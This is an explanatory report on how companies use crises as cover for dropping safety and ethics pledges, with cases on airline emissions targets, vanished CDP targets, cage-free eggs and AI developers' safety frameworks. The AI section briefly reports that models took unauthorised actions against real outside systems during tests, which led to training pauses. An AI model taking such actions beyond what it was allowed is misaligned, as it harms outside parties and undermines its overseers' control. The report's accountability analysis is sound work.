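# External shocks as cover for abandoning corporate safety and ethics pledges

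## What counts as using a crisis as cover

A corporate pledge is a company's public promise to do, limit or stop something when the law does not require it to. Food companies have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, manufacturers to cut their emissions, and clothing brands to hold suppliers to labour standards. Since 2023, AI developers have promised to test their models for severe dangers and to hold back the ones they cannot make safe. Companies keep such promises mostly to protect their reputation with the customers, investors, campaigners and staff who remember them. A company that wants to drop a pledge therefore cares a good deal about how the decision looks, and a crisis can make it look much better.

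A pledge lapses when the company breaks, delays or weakens it. The plainest way is to miss the target and admit it. The company can also postpone the deadline, narrow the promise (for example, from all its markets to Europe only), or make it conditional by adding words such as "where supply allows". It can delete the web page that states the pledge, or leave the page up and stop publishing progress figures, which is easy to do and hard to spot because the page stays the same. After the 2025 deadline for cage-free eggs had passed, the Humane League, in *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026), separated the companies that had revised their timelines from those that had gone quiet. An unannounced change is a deletion, postponement, narrowing or rewording made without notice or stated reasons.

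An external shock is a sudden change outside the company that raises the cost of keeping a pledge or draws attention away from it. The three kinds of shock differ in how well an outsider can check them.

- **Supply or cost shock.** The promised thing becomes scarce or dear: a disease kills the flocks, a war closes a shipping route. Prices and shipment figures usually exist, so anyone can look up how bad it was.
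- **Competitive shock.** A rival releases a much better product, or skips a safeguard that everyone else pays for. The company can still do what it promised, but it expects to lose sales or position by doing so. It makes that estimate itself, and outsiders have little to hold it against.
- **Political or geopolitical shock.** A government turns hostile to the pledge, or a conflict rearranges what governments want from companies. A threat of lawsuits or lost contracts raises the cost of keeping a promise. Mere official indifference only lowers the cost of breaking it, which is a much worse reason to stop.

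A company uses a shock as cover when it uses the shock to excuse or distract from a lapse that was likely anyway, or that it could have avoided at a bearable cost. In a forced lapse, the company would have kept its pledge without the shock. But a company that was keeping its pledge before the shock, and could have continued by paying a little more, is also using the shock as cover if it blames the shock for stopping.

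The definition requires the company to use the shock as an excuse, so a company that misses its target in a pandemic year but blames its own late start does not meet it. The definition does not require bad faith, since managers can sincerely believe a wrong excuse. "Bearable" is the weak point because there is no agreed number for it. The best measure is usually what comparable companies paid to keep the same promise through the same shock.

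### Excuse and distraction

A crisis can give a company cover for abandoning a pledge by serving as an excuse or a distraction. If it serves as an excuse, people notice the lapse but blame the company less because they attribute it to the crisis. If it serves as a distraction, fewer people notice the lapse.

The best evidence on excuses comes from company earnings, where managers face the same temptation every quarter. In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, about 100 American firms, including the grocery chain Winn-Dixie, blamed the attacks for bad results (Drake 2004, *Explaining poor financial performance to analysts*). The explanation was fair for airlines but made little sense for some other firms. In *To blame or not to blame*, Barton and Mercer (2005) tested whether such excuses work even when they are implausible, using an experiment with 124 financial analysts. Drake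 describes the design from an earlier version of the study with 94 analysts. All of them saw the same bad results from the same company. One group got no explanation. Another read that management blamed an earthquake in Turkey with its epicentre near the company's stores. A third read the same excuse, but with the epicentre far away.

Analysts who read the plausible excuse gave higher forecasts and valuations than those who read none. Analysts who read the implausible excuse gave lower forecasts than those who read none, apparently because they reasoned that a company with no better excuse must be in real trouble.

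The analysts rewarded plausible explanations, which were not necessarily true. A nearby earthquake may or may not have caused a company's bad results. When a real shock hits a whole industry, every company in it has a plausible excuse, including those that were already failing. Professional analysts are also harder to convince than most readers of a sustainability page.

The most famous document on using a crisis as a distraction also dates from 11 September 2001, when Jo Moore, an adviser in the British government, sent a memo calling it "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2019) covers the same habit in American presidents, comparing every executive order signed from 1979 to 2016 with how much of the evening news the top three stories filled. When those stories filled five more minutes of the next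 day's news, the chance that the president had signed an order was 2.3 percentage points higher, from a base of 10%. This pattern appeared only when the opposing party controlled Congress and an order was likely to draw criticism.

The pattern also appeared only for news that the White House could see coming, such as campaign events and sports. Orders did not cluster around earthquakes, terrorist attacks or mass shootings. This suggests that companies are unlikely to bury an abandoned pledge on the first day of a sudden shock, since few organisations react as quickly as Jo Moore did. A pandemic or a war that fills the news for months is different, because by the second month a company can predict the coverage and plan around it.

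Some companies try to distract investors from bad news. American firms must report major events to the securities regulator on a form called the 8-K, and Roddel (2023), in *Companies hide negative news by issuing unrelated press releases alongside SEC filings*, reports on a study of close to 50,000 of these filings. Firms with bad news to file were 7 percent more likely to issue an unrelated press release around the same time, according to the researchers' own summary, *How Companies Distract Investors When Disclosing Bad News* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022).

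Similar moves by competitors can give a company as much cover as a busy news day. Roddel (2021) describes in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* how one carmaker's recall tends to prompt a cluster of recalls by its rivals, because the first company in the news is hurt most. Weber and Wasner make a related argument in *Sellers' Inflation, Profits and Conflict* that a cost shock across a sector lets large firms raise prices together. A company that drops a pledge in the same month as ten competitors probably stands out far less than one that does so alone.

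### Judging without seeing the motive

Memos like Moore's rarely become public. The recall researchers did not say whether carmakers time their recalls "consciously or unconsciously". Even a solid statistical pattern describes a population, so a 7 percent difference across thousands of filings is almost no help in explaining why one company issued a particular press release.

Judging whether a company used a crisis as cover requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the shock. The natural place to start is the company's record before the shock. *Poor performance and the value of corporate honesty* (2015) studied companies that publicly explained bad results, and found that those that blamed outside factors had already been doing badly for internal reasons. After the announcement, the companies that had blamed themselves began to recover, while those that had blamed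 others stayed weak. The paper concludes that the companies blaming others were not being truthful. That goes a little too far, since a weak company can also be unlucky, but checking a company's explanation against its record is the right method.

In a hypothetical case, three drinks makers each promise to use only recycled plastic in their bottles within ten years. After nine years, a shock doubles the price of recycled plastic, and all three stop increasing their share of it for the final year. If each company would otherwise have continued at its average pace from the first nine years, the part of its shortfall due to the shock is the share it would have reached minus the share it actually reached.

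| Share of goal reached one year before deadline | Expected at deadline without shock | Actual at deadline | Shortfall | Part due to shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 20% | 80 points | 2 points (3% of shortfall) |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 10 points | 10 points (all of it) |
| 63% | 70% | 63% | 37 points | 7 points (19% of shortfall) |

The firm at 20% would have needed another 36 years at its old pace to meet its pledge. If it blames the price of plastic, it is using the price as cover, even though the price did double.

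The lapse by the firm at 90% looks forced, but the test of bearable cost still applies. Suppose the last tenth of its plastic would have cost an extra \$2 million at the new price, and the firm earns \$400 million a year. The extra cost is half a percent of its profit, which is hard to call unbearable. If there was no recycled plastic to buy at any price, the lapse was forced. Even then, the shock excuses only a delay as long as the shock itself. A firm that needed one more year before a one-year shock still needs one more year after it, so the shock alone would not explain a five-year postponement.

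The firm at 63% is the mixed case, and probably the most common one in practice. The shock was real, but the pledge was already behind schedule. At seven points a year, the firm would have been a little over four years late anyway, and the shock added one more year. An honest announcement would give both reasons. If the firm moves its deadline back five years and mentions only the price of plastic, the shock accounts for about one year of the delay and the firm is using it as cover for the rest. If it scraps the pledge altogether, the shock explains very little of that decision, because a bad year doesn't justify abandoning a permanent goal.

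The straight-line assumption can mislead in both directions. The firm at 20% might have signed a contract years ago with a recycling plant that was due to open in the final year and could cover the remaining 80%. If the shock stopped the plant, then the shock does explain why the firm fell short. The firm at 90% might have left the hardest tenth for last and never had a plan for it. Contracts signed and budgets approved before the shock are better evidence than the average pace, when outsiders can get them.

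### Promises with a condition instead of a date

AI developers make their main pledges in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do when a risk appears. In the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve developers had published a framework by December 2025, ten of them from the original sixteen, going by the list in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act and a California law, SB 53, increasingly require such frameworks. Publishing one is therefore no longer always a pledge in the strict sense, though companies still choose much of what goes into it.

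Most frameworks are built around a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the example of a model that could coach a malicious amateur well enough to give him a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. In this example, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It must also store the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Until it can do both, it may neither deploy nor keep the model.

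That last part is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Most frameworks hedge the commitment with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

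A company can pause training without having committed to do so. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several, after their models took unauthorised actions against real outside systems during tests, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In November, Anthropic put off training its latest model, again over safety, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment that February, so it was free not to pause either time.

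A conditional pledge, unlike a dated one, falls due only when a measurement shows that its condition has been met, and the company usually does the measuring. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models had clearly approached some thresholds but that it was unsure whether they had passed them. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models were available. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also relay the company's admission that the prospect of costly safeguards or a pause gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold reached. A developer can therefore let a conditional pledge lapse without missing a deadline by testing weakly or redefining the threshold.

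There is also no figure like 20% or 90% to compare with the record. The nearest equivalent is to compare the developer's progress on the safeguards for the next threshold with how close its models were to reaching it. If the developer had barely started on the safeguards when a rival pulled ahead, the rival did not cause the delay.

Some frameworks also specify in advance the shock that would release a company from its promise. The Carnegie Endowment piece suggested that early frameworks include an "escape clause" allowing a developer to stop complying if someone who ignores the rules is close to building more capable models. Such a promise is a competitor-contingent commitment, one that applies only if rivals behave in a stated way or that the company may relax if they do not. A developer that invokes the clause may still be complying with the terms of its pledge. Whether it is also using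 the rival as cover depends on whether the rival was in fact that close and careless, and on whether the developer could realistically have kept its safeguards anyway.

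## How to find an unannounced change, shown on corporate emissions targets

Someone has to notice a lapse before anyone can ask whether a shock excuses it, and companies often make lapses hard to notice. Corporate emissions targets are useful for learning how to find them because thousands of companies have set one, most targets contain a number and a date, and companies have been changing them for long enough that there are past cases to study.

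*Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) describes six companies that changed their climate targets in ways few readers would notice. Tatlow leads the data work at the Net Zero Tracker, which records the climate targets of countries, cities and companies, so it has old versions to compare with new ones. All six companies disclosed the change somewhere, but a customer who remembered the original promise would probably think it still stood. UBS mentioned a ten-year delay on page 44 of a sustainability report, and Wells Fargo put the end of one set of targets in a dropdown on its website.

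Finding such a change takes five steps, in this order:

1. Recover the original wording and its date.
2. Compare later versions with it.
3. Check the scope, the baseline year and the denominator.
4. Find the last progress report.
5. Look for a stated reason.

The airline Finnair is a useful case to follow through all five, because a journalist reported that one of its targets had vanished, and the report was only partly right.

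### The original wording

The best starting points are dated documents that the company can't quietly edit, such as annual reports, press releases carried by a news service, and web archive captures. The promise is worth copying word for word, because journalists and companies both shorten promises.

Finnair's *Annual Report* (2018) includes, in a table of performance measures, a target to cut carbon dioxide per revenue tonne kilometre by 17% between 2013 and 2020. A revenue tonne kilometre is one tonne of paying passengers or cargo carried for one kilometre. Elsewhere, the report describes the target as a 17% cut in "carbon dioxide emissions", with no denominator. These are very different promises for a growing airline. Finnair's emissions from jet fuel rose by 23% between 2017 and 2019, while its emissions per tonne kilometre barely changed.

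Public databases are of limited help. Many companies report their targets in an annual climate questionnaire from CDP, a nonprofit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*, CDP has removed a search function that gave the public access to a small number of company responses, though it still licenses the data to academics at a discount.

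### Comparing versions

When a company replaces a single number with a range, the change is harder to spot in a side-by-side comparison than a new number would be. Volvo had promised to cut its emissions by 75% by 2030 and now promises 65–75%. Shell's 2030 target for cutting carbon intensity went from 20% to 15–20%. Both ranges include the old number, so anyone who searches for it will find it and may conclude that nothing has changed. But a company meets its target by reaching the bottom of the range, so Volvo is now committed to only 65% and Shell to 15%.

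Companies also tend to describe a weaker target in neutral words, which make good search terms. UBS "replaced" its target, HSBC "revisited" its own, Volvo made an "adjustment" and Wells Fargo wrote of "adjusting". Tractor Supply, an American retail chain, wrote plainly that it would withdraw its carbon goals, but only in the fifth item of a five-item list. Tatlow gives Shell some credit for printing the earlier targets beside the new ones, though in small print on page 49. Some AI developers attach a changelog to their safety policies, which saves readers this work if it is complete.

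A missing line is harder to see than a changed one, so it helps to check each line of the old version against the new one. The table of environmental targets in Finnair's *Annual Report 2020* is much like the earlier one, but it omits the 17% target and labels the climate targets that replaced it "New".

The versions also need dates. One copy of Finnair's *Our targets and commitments* mentions the need to work towards net-zero emissions by 2050. Another copy is almost identical but lacks that clause. Without dates, a reader can't tell whether Finnair removed the clause or added it.

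### Scope, baseline and denominator

A company can weaken a target without changing its headline number by counting fewer of its emissions. Companies sort emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what a company emits directly, for example by burning fuel. Scope 2 comes from the energy it buys, mostly electricity. Scope 3 is everything else in its value chain, including emissions from suppliers, customers and, for a bank, the companies it lends to. Wells Fargo dropped its scope 3 targets, which probably covered nearly all the emissions that matter for a bank. HSBC had promised net zero by 2030 across its operations, travel and supply chain. It replaced that with a 40% cut and moved net zero to 2050.

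The baseline is the year from which a company measures its cut. In the foreword to its *Sustainability Report 2019*, Finnair celebrates a 27.4% fall in emissions per tonne kilometre since 2005. Sixteen pages later, it reports an 8.8% fall in the same measure for the same year since 2013, the baseline in its pledge. Both figures are correct, but readers can use only the second to judge whether Finnair was keeping its pledge.

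Finnair has changed all three features over the years.

| Promise | Baseline | What the number counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% cut | 2013 | CO2 per tonne kilometre | 2020 |
| 50% cut | 2019 | Total CO2, after offsets | 2025 |
| Carbon neutrality | None | Total CO2, after offsets | 2045, later replaced by net zero in 2050 |
| 34.5% cut | 2023 | Greenhouse gases per tonne kilometre, including fuel production | 2033 |

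The 50% cut was probably more ambitious than the 17% one, but it was measured from 2019, a year of high emissions for Finnair. Measured from 2017, the same end point would have been a 39% cut. Offsets also count towards the 50% target, so the airline could pay for reductions elsewhere. The 34.5% cut allows no offsets, but it is per tonne kilometre, and Finnair estimates that it amounts to about 13% in absolute terms.

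Finnair's 2020 results show how much it matters whether a target measures total emissions or emissions per tonne kilometre. Total emissions fell by 67.7% because the pandemic kept most of its planes on the ground, which put Finnair five years ahead of schedule on its new target. But the planes that flew were emptier, so emissions per tonne kilometre rose by 21%, from 785 to 949 grams, and by the old target 2020 was its worst year in a long time.

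### The last progress report

An investigator can learn from the last progress report how far the company had got towards its target and when it stopped talking about it. They need both facts to test any later claim that a crisis made the company drop the target.

Columbia News Service reported that by 2020 the 17% target had disappeared from Finnair's financial statements. The 2020 annual report is consistent with this, but Finnair had not dropped the target silently. On page 20 of its sustainability report for 2019, it called the target "unreachable" and said it expected to get to 12–13% by the end of 2020. It explained that it had grown faster than the market and that its schedule for replacing old aircraft had changed, and it did not blame the pandemic.

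Finnair's published figures imply that it emitted about 861 grams per tonne kilometre in 2013, so its target of a 17% cut meant reaching about 715 grams. In 2020 it emitted 949 grams, which was 10% above the 2013 level and missed the target by 27 percentage points. Finnair had expected to miss by four or five points before the pandemic, and the pandemic added the other 22 or so. If Finnair had not disclosed the expected miss in its 2019 report, it could have blamed the pandemic for all 27 points, and few people would have doubted it.

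The company's progress on emissions is harder to trace after that report. Finnair published no separate sustainability report for 2020 and covered the subject in its annual report instead. The appendix to Finnair's *Information on the use of the state aid received* (2021) refers readers to CDP for detailed progress on emissions, but they need a membership to see it.

### The stated reason

In March 2020, Finnair announced a plan to halve its net emissions by 2025 and called it the most ambitious in the aviation industry. The announcement does not mention the existing target, which was due to expire that December. Finnair admitted and explained missing that target in one document, then presented the replacement in another without connecting the two. It did not announce that it had removed the old target from the table.

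If a company does give a reason, researchers can check it against the dates from the earlier steps. When Finnair later replaced its target of carbon neutrality by 2045 with net zero by 2050, it cited its position after the pandemic, the closure of Russian airspace and the changing role of offsets. According to FlightGlobal, the airline said it had set the 2045 target in 2019, before the pandemic. But Finnair published that target in March 2020, and in June 2021, after more than a year of nearly empty airports, it wrote that it had decided to stick to its targets. The pandemic alone is therefore a weak reason for the later change. The airspace closure is a better one, since it came after 2021 and Finnair's business depends on flights between Europe and Asia. The changing role of offsets has little to do with any shock, and Finnair conceded that its old goal had relied largely on them.

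Other companies have put the old target, the new target and the reason in one place. The fuel producer Neste had promised to halve its operational emissions by 2030 and reach carbon-neutral production by 2035. AIN's *SAF Producer Walks Back Some Climate Goals* (2025) reports that Neste replaced these targets with a 50% cut by 2035 and an 80% cut by 2040, because the investments needed were "not currently realistic" given its finances. Air New Zealand scrapped its 2030 target outright and blamed costly and scarce solutions, according to ABC News' *Air New Zealand scraps its 2030 carbon emissions target*. Because both companies gave their reasons, outsiders can dispute them.

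### What became of 1,041 targets

Individual cases can't show how common unannounced changes are. Jiang, Kim and Lu provide the best evidence in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025). They took every company in CDP's data with a suitable emissions target ending in 2020 and looked up what had happened to the target.

A target qualified if it covered more than 80% of the company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions and ran for more than three years. That left 1,041 companies, which together emitted about 5% of the world's greenhouse gases. Their average target was a 24% cut. The researchers then sorted the companies by what each had reported to CDP.

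- **Achieved** (633 companies, 60.8%): the company reported that it had reached the target.
- **Failed** (88 companies, 8.5%): it was still reporting on the target in the 2021 survey, which covered 2020, and had not reached it.
- **Disappeared** (320 companies, 30.7%): it stopped reporting on the target before the 2021 survey, without having reached it.

A typical company whose target disappeared might set it in 2016, report progress in 2017 and 2018, and leave it out from 2019 onwards while still answering the rest of the questionnaire. The count of 320 excludes companies that had stopped answering CDP altogether, since a merger or bankruptcy could explain their missing targets. It may be an undercount, because a company with one achieved target and one missing target was classed as achieved.

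Jiang and colleagues think the 320 companies in the disappeared group include both companies that silently removed a target they were going to miss and companies that replaced it with a more ambitious one for a later year. On average, the disappeared group had cut emissions about as much as the achieved group, but its members were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years.

The researchers could still work out the result for those companies that had promised an absolute cut, by comparing each company's 2020 emissions with the level it had promised. Columbia News Service puts the number of such companies at 117, of which 74 (63.2%) would have missed their targets.

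How many companies really missed their targets depends on what one assumes about the other 203.

| Assumption about the 320 disappeared companies | Total that missed | Share of 1,041 |
|---|---|---|
| None missed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Only the 74 with a calculated miss | 162 | 15.6% |
| 63.2% of all 320 missed | 290 | 27.9% |
| All missed | 408 | 39.2% |

About 28% is the most natural estimate, more than three times the failure rate visible in the disclosures. It assumes that companies with intensity targets, such as emissions per tonne of product, missed as often as those with absolute targets, which could be wrong in either direction. A growing company can meet an intensity target more easily than an absolute one. But in 2020 the pandemic probably helped companies meet absolute targets by shutting factories and offices, and it could cause a company to miss an intensity target, as it did for Finnair.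 The second row doesn't need this assumption, and even there the true number of misses is nearly double the visible number.

The pandemic explains little of this, because only 15% of the disappearances, about 48 companies, happened in 2020. The great majority of companies had stopped mentioning their targets before the virus existed, so they apparently didn't need it as an excuse or a distraction.

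### Why silence pays

Even among the 88 companies whose failure was recorded in CDP's data, few admitted it. The researchers found 2020 sustainability reports for 78 of them. Of these reports, 26 acknowledged the missed target, and 16 did so in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". None of the 88 companies issued a press release about the result, though 12 companies that met their targets did.

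Journalists covered only three of the 88 missed targets, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three companies had admitted the miss in their own reports. The researchers found no coverage of any target that had disappeared. Journalists seem to report a missed target only if the company discloses it.

Jiang and colleagues then checked whether companies were penalized for missing their targets. They looked at share prices and trading volume around the days when the results came out, shareholders' environmental proposals, the tone of media coverage, and scores from agencies that rate companies' environmental records. They found no significant penalty on any of these measures. To test whether the pandemic had made people more forgiving, they repeated the analysis without the industries whose revenue had changed most in 2020, and the result was the same. The one exception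 in these extra tests was that companies that had missed an unambitious target got a lower score from one rating agency.

Announcing a target, by contrast, brought companies better scores from the rating agencies and more favorable media coverage, though it did not raise their share prices. The press covered 89 companies for setting a target but only 51 for the outcome. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and face no penalty if it failed to meet it.

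FedEx and Kraft Heinz may have fared worse. In the days around the news stories, FedEx shares did about 4% worse than expected and Kraft Heinz shares almost 6% worse, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are very weak evidence, since other news could have moved the shares. If the effect is real, investors punished two of the few companies that had admitted what had happened to their targets.

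All of this evidence comes from what companies chose to tell CDP. Companies that report to CDP and set long-term targets are larger and have better environmental records than most, so other companies probably do worse.

### More disclosure rules, more disappearances

Surprisingly, the study found that 34% of companies had a target that disappeared in countries where they must publish environmental information, compared with 22% in countries without such rules. Companies in countries with these rules were also less likely to achieve their targets.

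Jiang and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. Companies under disclosure rules may face more pressure to meet their targets, which makes an open failure more damaging and a quiet removal more attractive. They compare this to firms that leave the stock market to escape financial regulators. Alternatively, companies in countries without rules may report success more loosely. In that case, the rules mainly prevented false claims of success rather than causing more disappearances.

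The study can't separate these explanations. Targets disappeared at 22% of American companies and 35% of companies in the European Union, but any other difference between American and European business could contribute to the gap, so it doesn't show that disclosure rules backfire. A law that requires companies to publish their emissions does not necessarily require them to say what happened to an old target, and the researchers recommend rules that make companies report yearly progress on each one.

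Targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and at companies whose emissions the media had covered heavily. The coverage may have discouraged those companies from quietly dropping their targets, or companies with good results may have attracted more coverage.

### Bad news on Fridays

Companies that must publish bad news can still choose the day. In a 2005 working paper, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet compared the profit figures companies released on Fridays with those released on other weekdays. Friday announcements were 45% more likely to disappoint investors. They also drew about 10% less unusual trading, which suggests that the coming weekend distracted investors.

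The final version, *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2009), concentrates on investors and no longer has "Firm Reaction" in its title. DellaVigna and Pollet report that share prices responded 15% less at first to news released on a Friday than to news released on other days, and 70% more later. Part of the effect may come from the kind of company that reports on a Friday evening, since such companies seem to get a muted response on other days too.

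This, together with the finding that American presidents signed more contentious orders when they could expect busy news days, makes it plausible that companies also time the announcement of a broken pledge, though it is not direct evidence that they do. Listed companies must publish their profits every quarter and can choose only when to do it, but most companies do not have to report what happened to an emissions target. They can choose never to mention it, and the 320 disappearances suggest that this is more common than announcing it.

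The timing of a single announcement is also weak evidence about motive. Suppose 30% of announcements on other days disappoint and the rate on Fridays is 45% higher. About 44% of Friday announcements would then disappoint, and most still would not. Finnair disclosed that it had moved a target from 2045 to 2050 together with the news that an outside body had approved its 2033 target. The approval may have softened the reaction to the delay, but Finnair had reviewed both targets at the same time, which was an ordinary reason to publish them together. An odd date or a convenient piece of good news is a reason to read the rest of the document carefully.

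## How to test a crisis excuse, shown on cage-free eggs and bird flu

When a company blames a crisis for a broken pledge, outsiders can usually test the claim. Cage-free eggs are a good example because hundreds of food companies made the same pledge for the United States, mostly with the same deadline. Bird flu then killed a large part of the country's hens, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) tracks how many are left and how they are housed.

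Five questions cover most of what an outsider can check:

1. Was the company on course before the shock?
2. Did comparable companies deliver through the same shock?
3. Did the shock damage the thing the pledge depended on?
4. Did the lapse end when the shock eased?
5. Did the company set a new date and keep reporting?

### The pledges and the outbreaks

A battery cage gives each hen less room than a sheet of paper. Cage-free hens live in a barn or other open space where they can walk around, though many never go outdoors. Companies made most of the American pledges to give up caged eggs between about 2015 and 2018, when animal welfare groups were campaigning hard for them, and most had a deadline of the end of 2025. Chick-fil-A, a fast-food chain, gave itself until the end of 2026. The companies already knew that bird flu could raise egg prices, because an outbreak in 2015 had done so just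 as the first of them were making their pledges.

The virus came back in February 2022. By April 2026, egg farms had lost 151.2 million laying hens to it, according to The Poultry Site's *US egg prices fall sharply as flock rebuilds after HPAI losses* (2026). The retail price of a dozen eggs was about $5 at the end of 2022, fell, and then rose to $5.90 in February 2025. A year later it was $2.50, according to Agri-Pulse's *Egg prices avoid past spikes with fewer HPAI cases* (2026), and by April 2026 it was $2.25.

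The cage-free flock grew over the whole period but shrank in two of the bird flu years. The year-end figures below are from USDA's *Egg Markets Overview* (2026). For July 2026, USDA (2026) counted 148.8 million cage-free hens, out of the 312 million hens laying eggs for eating reported in USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026).

| Date | Cage-free hens (millions) | Share of US laying hens |
|---|---|---|
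| End of 2015 | 37.3 | 12.7% |
| End of 2018 | 59.9 | 17.8% |
| End of 2021 | 111.1 | 33.6% |
| End of 2022 | 106.0 | 33.4% |
| End of 2023 | 123.9 | 38.5% |
| End of 2024 | 120.2 | 38.7% |
| End of 2025 | 140.5 | 45.8% |
| July 2026 | 148.8 | 47.7% |

*Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) has the fullest collection of company excuses. Bollard and Buckland both worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds the groups campaigning for these pledges, and Bollard calls the excuses "galling". They have a stake in the argument, so their figures need checking against other sources where possible. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Target won't meet its cage-free egg goal in 2025* (2024) helps because it was published before egg prices peaked and gives several companies' own cage-free percentages.

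| Company | What it reported or said |
|---|---|
| Walmart | Cage-free eggs were 21% of its US egg sales in 2023. It said customers and suppliers had not kept pace with its aspiration. |
| Kroger | It said its customers' purchases of cage-free eggs had "increased slowly". |
| Target | In 2023 it said bird flu had struck the two largest farms supplying its own brand of cage-free eggs. In July 2024 it said it would miss the goal, citing supply and affordability. |
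| Ahold Delhaize | In December 2024 it moved its deadline back by seven years. |
| Subway | In mid-2025 it still promised to finish that year, after years without a progress figure. |
| Chick-fil-A | By mid-2025 it blamed bird flu and "numerous industry dynamics" for doubts about its 2026 deadline. |
| Costco | It went from 97% cage-free in fiscal 2022 to 92% the next year, blamed bird flu and called the dip temporary. |
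| McDonald's, Starbucks, Amazon | All three had finished by mid-2025, McDonald's by August 2024. |

### Was the company on course?

Most companies had given themselves ten years to go cage-free, and bird flu returned about six years in. A company on schedule would have been more than halfway to its goal by then.

Walmart was not on track to meet its cage-free pledge. About seven years after the wave of pledges, 21% of the eggs it sold in the United States were cage-free, when 38.5% of the country's hens were. At its average pace, it would have reached about 27% by the deadline. Bird flu can't explain much of a gap that size, and Walmart doesn't claim that it does in the statement Bollard and Buckland quote. Kroger's statement is similar. Both supermarkets broke their pledges for ordinary commercial reasons and gave reasons of that kind, so they did not use the virus as cover in these statements,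 however weak the reasons may be.

Target is a harder case. Cage-free eggs rose from 57% to 68% of its egg revenue in the year to July 2024, while bird flu continued throughout. Another 17 months at that pace would have raised the share to about 84%. Revenue share also overstates progress, because cage-free eggs cost more. At the prices Bollard found in a Chicago Target in 2025, 68% of revenue would be 58% of cartons. Target was therefore going to miss its goal, though by much less than Walmart, and the trouble at its two main suppliers probably did slow it down.

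Bollard and Buckland accuse Target of waiting until the last minute, when it could blame bird flu and high egg prices. Their criticism of the timing is unfair. Seventeen months before its deadline, when a dozen eggs cost about $3.08, Target announced that it would miss it. It had mentioned the outbreaks at its suppliers a year before that.

They also write that neither Chick-fil-A nor the distributor US Foods, which blamed "market forces outside our control", had made much progress before the virus arrived. Chick-fil-A could refute this by publishing its figures, but it hasn't, so it has little claim to the benefit of the doubt.

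The same test works for the industry as a whole. Shetakis' *Liquid and Shell Egg Market News* (2024), a food distributor's market update from January of that year, put the flock needed to honour every US pledge at 221.4 million cage-free hens, excluding organic ones. USDA's figures show that the non-organic cage-free flock grew by 16.7 million hens a year from the end of 2018 to the end of 2021. Four more years at that pace would have brought it to about 160 million by the end of 2025, but it reached 119.6 million. The industry therefore ended 102 million hens short, and would have been 62 million short even without the slowdown. Even if bird flu caused the whole slowdown, it accounts for about two fifths of the gap.

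That estimate could be too high or too low. Companies may have planned a burst of buying near the deadline that the virus prevented. But farmers build cage-free barns when they have buyers, so part of the slowdown probably came from companies that weren't placing orders.

### Did comparable companies deliver?

Many companies met their cage-free pledges, some of them in the worst years of bird flu. Hershey completed its switch in 2022 and Campbell's in 2025, according to a Humane League press release carried in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026). The drugstore chains CVS and Walgreens finished years before their deadlines.

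Costco is the most informative peer because it published a figure for the damage. Bird flu lowered its cage-free share from 97% to 92%. Costco expected to recover, and it was among the companies that Bollard and Buckland listed as finished in 2025. About five points is therefore a reasonable first guess at how much the virus lowers the share of a grocer that has already lined up its suppliers. It would be strange if the same virus had lowered another grocer's share by 70 points.

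The laggards can fairly reply that going cage-free is easier for their peers. McDonald's decides which egg goes into a breakfast sandwich, and the customer never sees two prices. Food manufacturers can change recipes to use fewer eggs, as The Humane League says Conagra and CJ Schwan's did. A supermarket that drops its cheapest eggs has to worry that shoppers will buy all their groceries elsewhere. Even Costco is not quite comparable, since its customers pay a membership fee and are less likely to leave over a carton of eggs.

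This reply is somewhat convincing for Walmart, Kroger and Target, but not at all for Subway and Chick-fil-A, which are in the same business as McDonald's.

For the supermarkets, the best comparison is between their own stores in different states. In mid-2025, seven states required shops to sell only cage-free eggs, and Kroger and Target did so there. The company, the virus and the year were the same as in other states, and only the law differed. This shows that Kroger's shoppers will accept a shelf without caged eggs when competitors' shelves have none either, though it doesn't prove that Kroger could have bought enough cage-free eggs for every store in the country by 2025.

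### Did bird flu make cage-free eggs scarce?

A company that promised cage-free eggs depended on cage-free hens surviving. Bird flu killed both caged and cage-free hens, but in most available counts it killed caged hens at a higher rate.

| Period | Share of caged flock lost | Share of non-organic cage-free flock lost |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| 1 January to 27 March 2026 | 7.8% | 1.8% |

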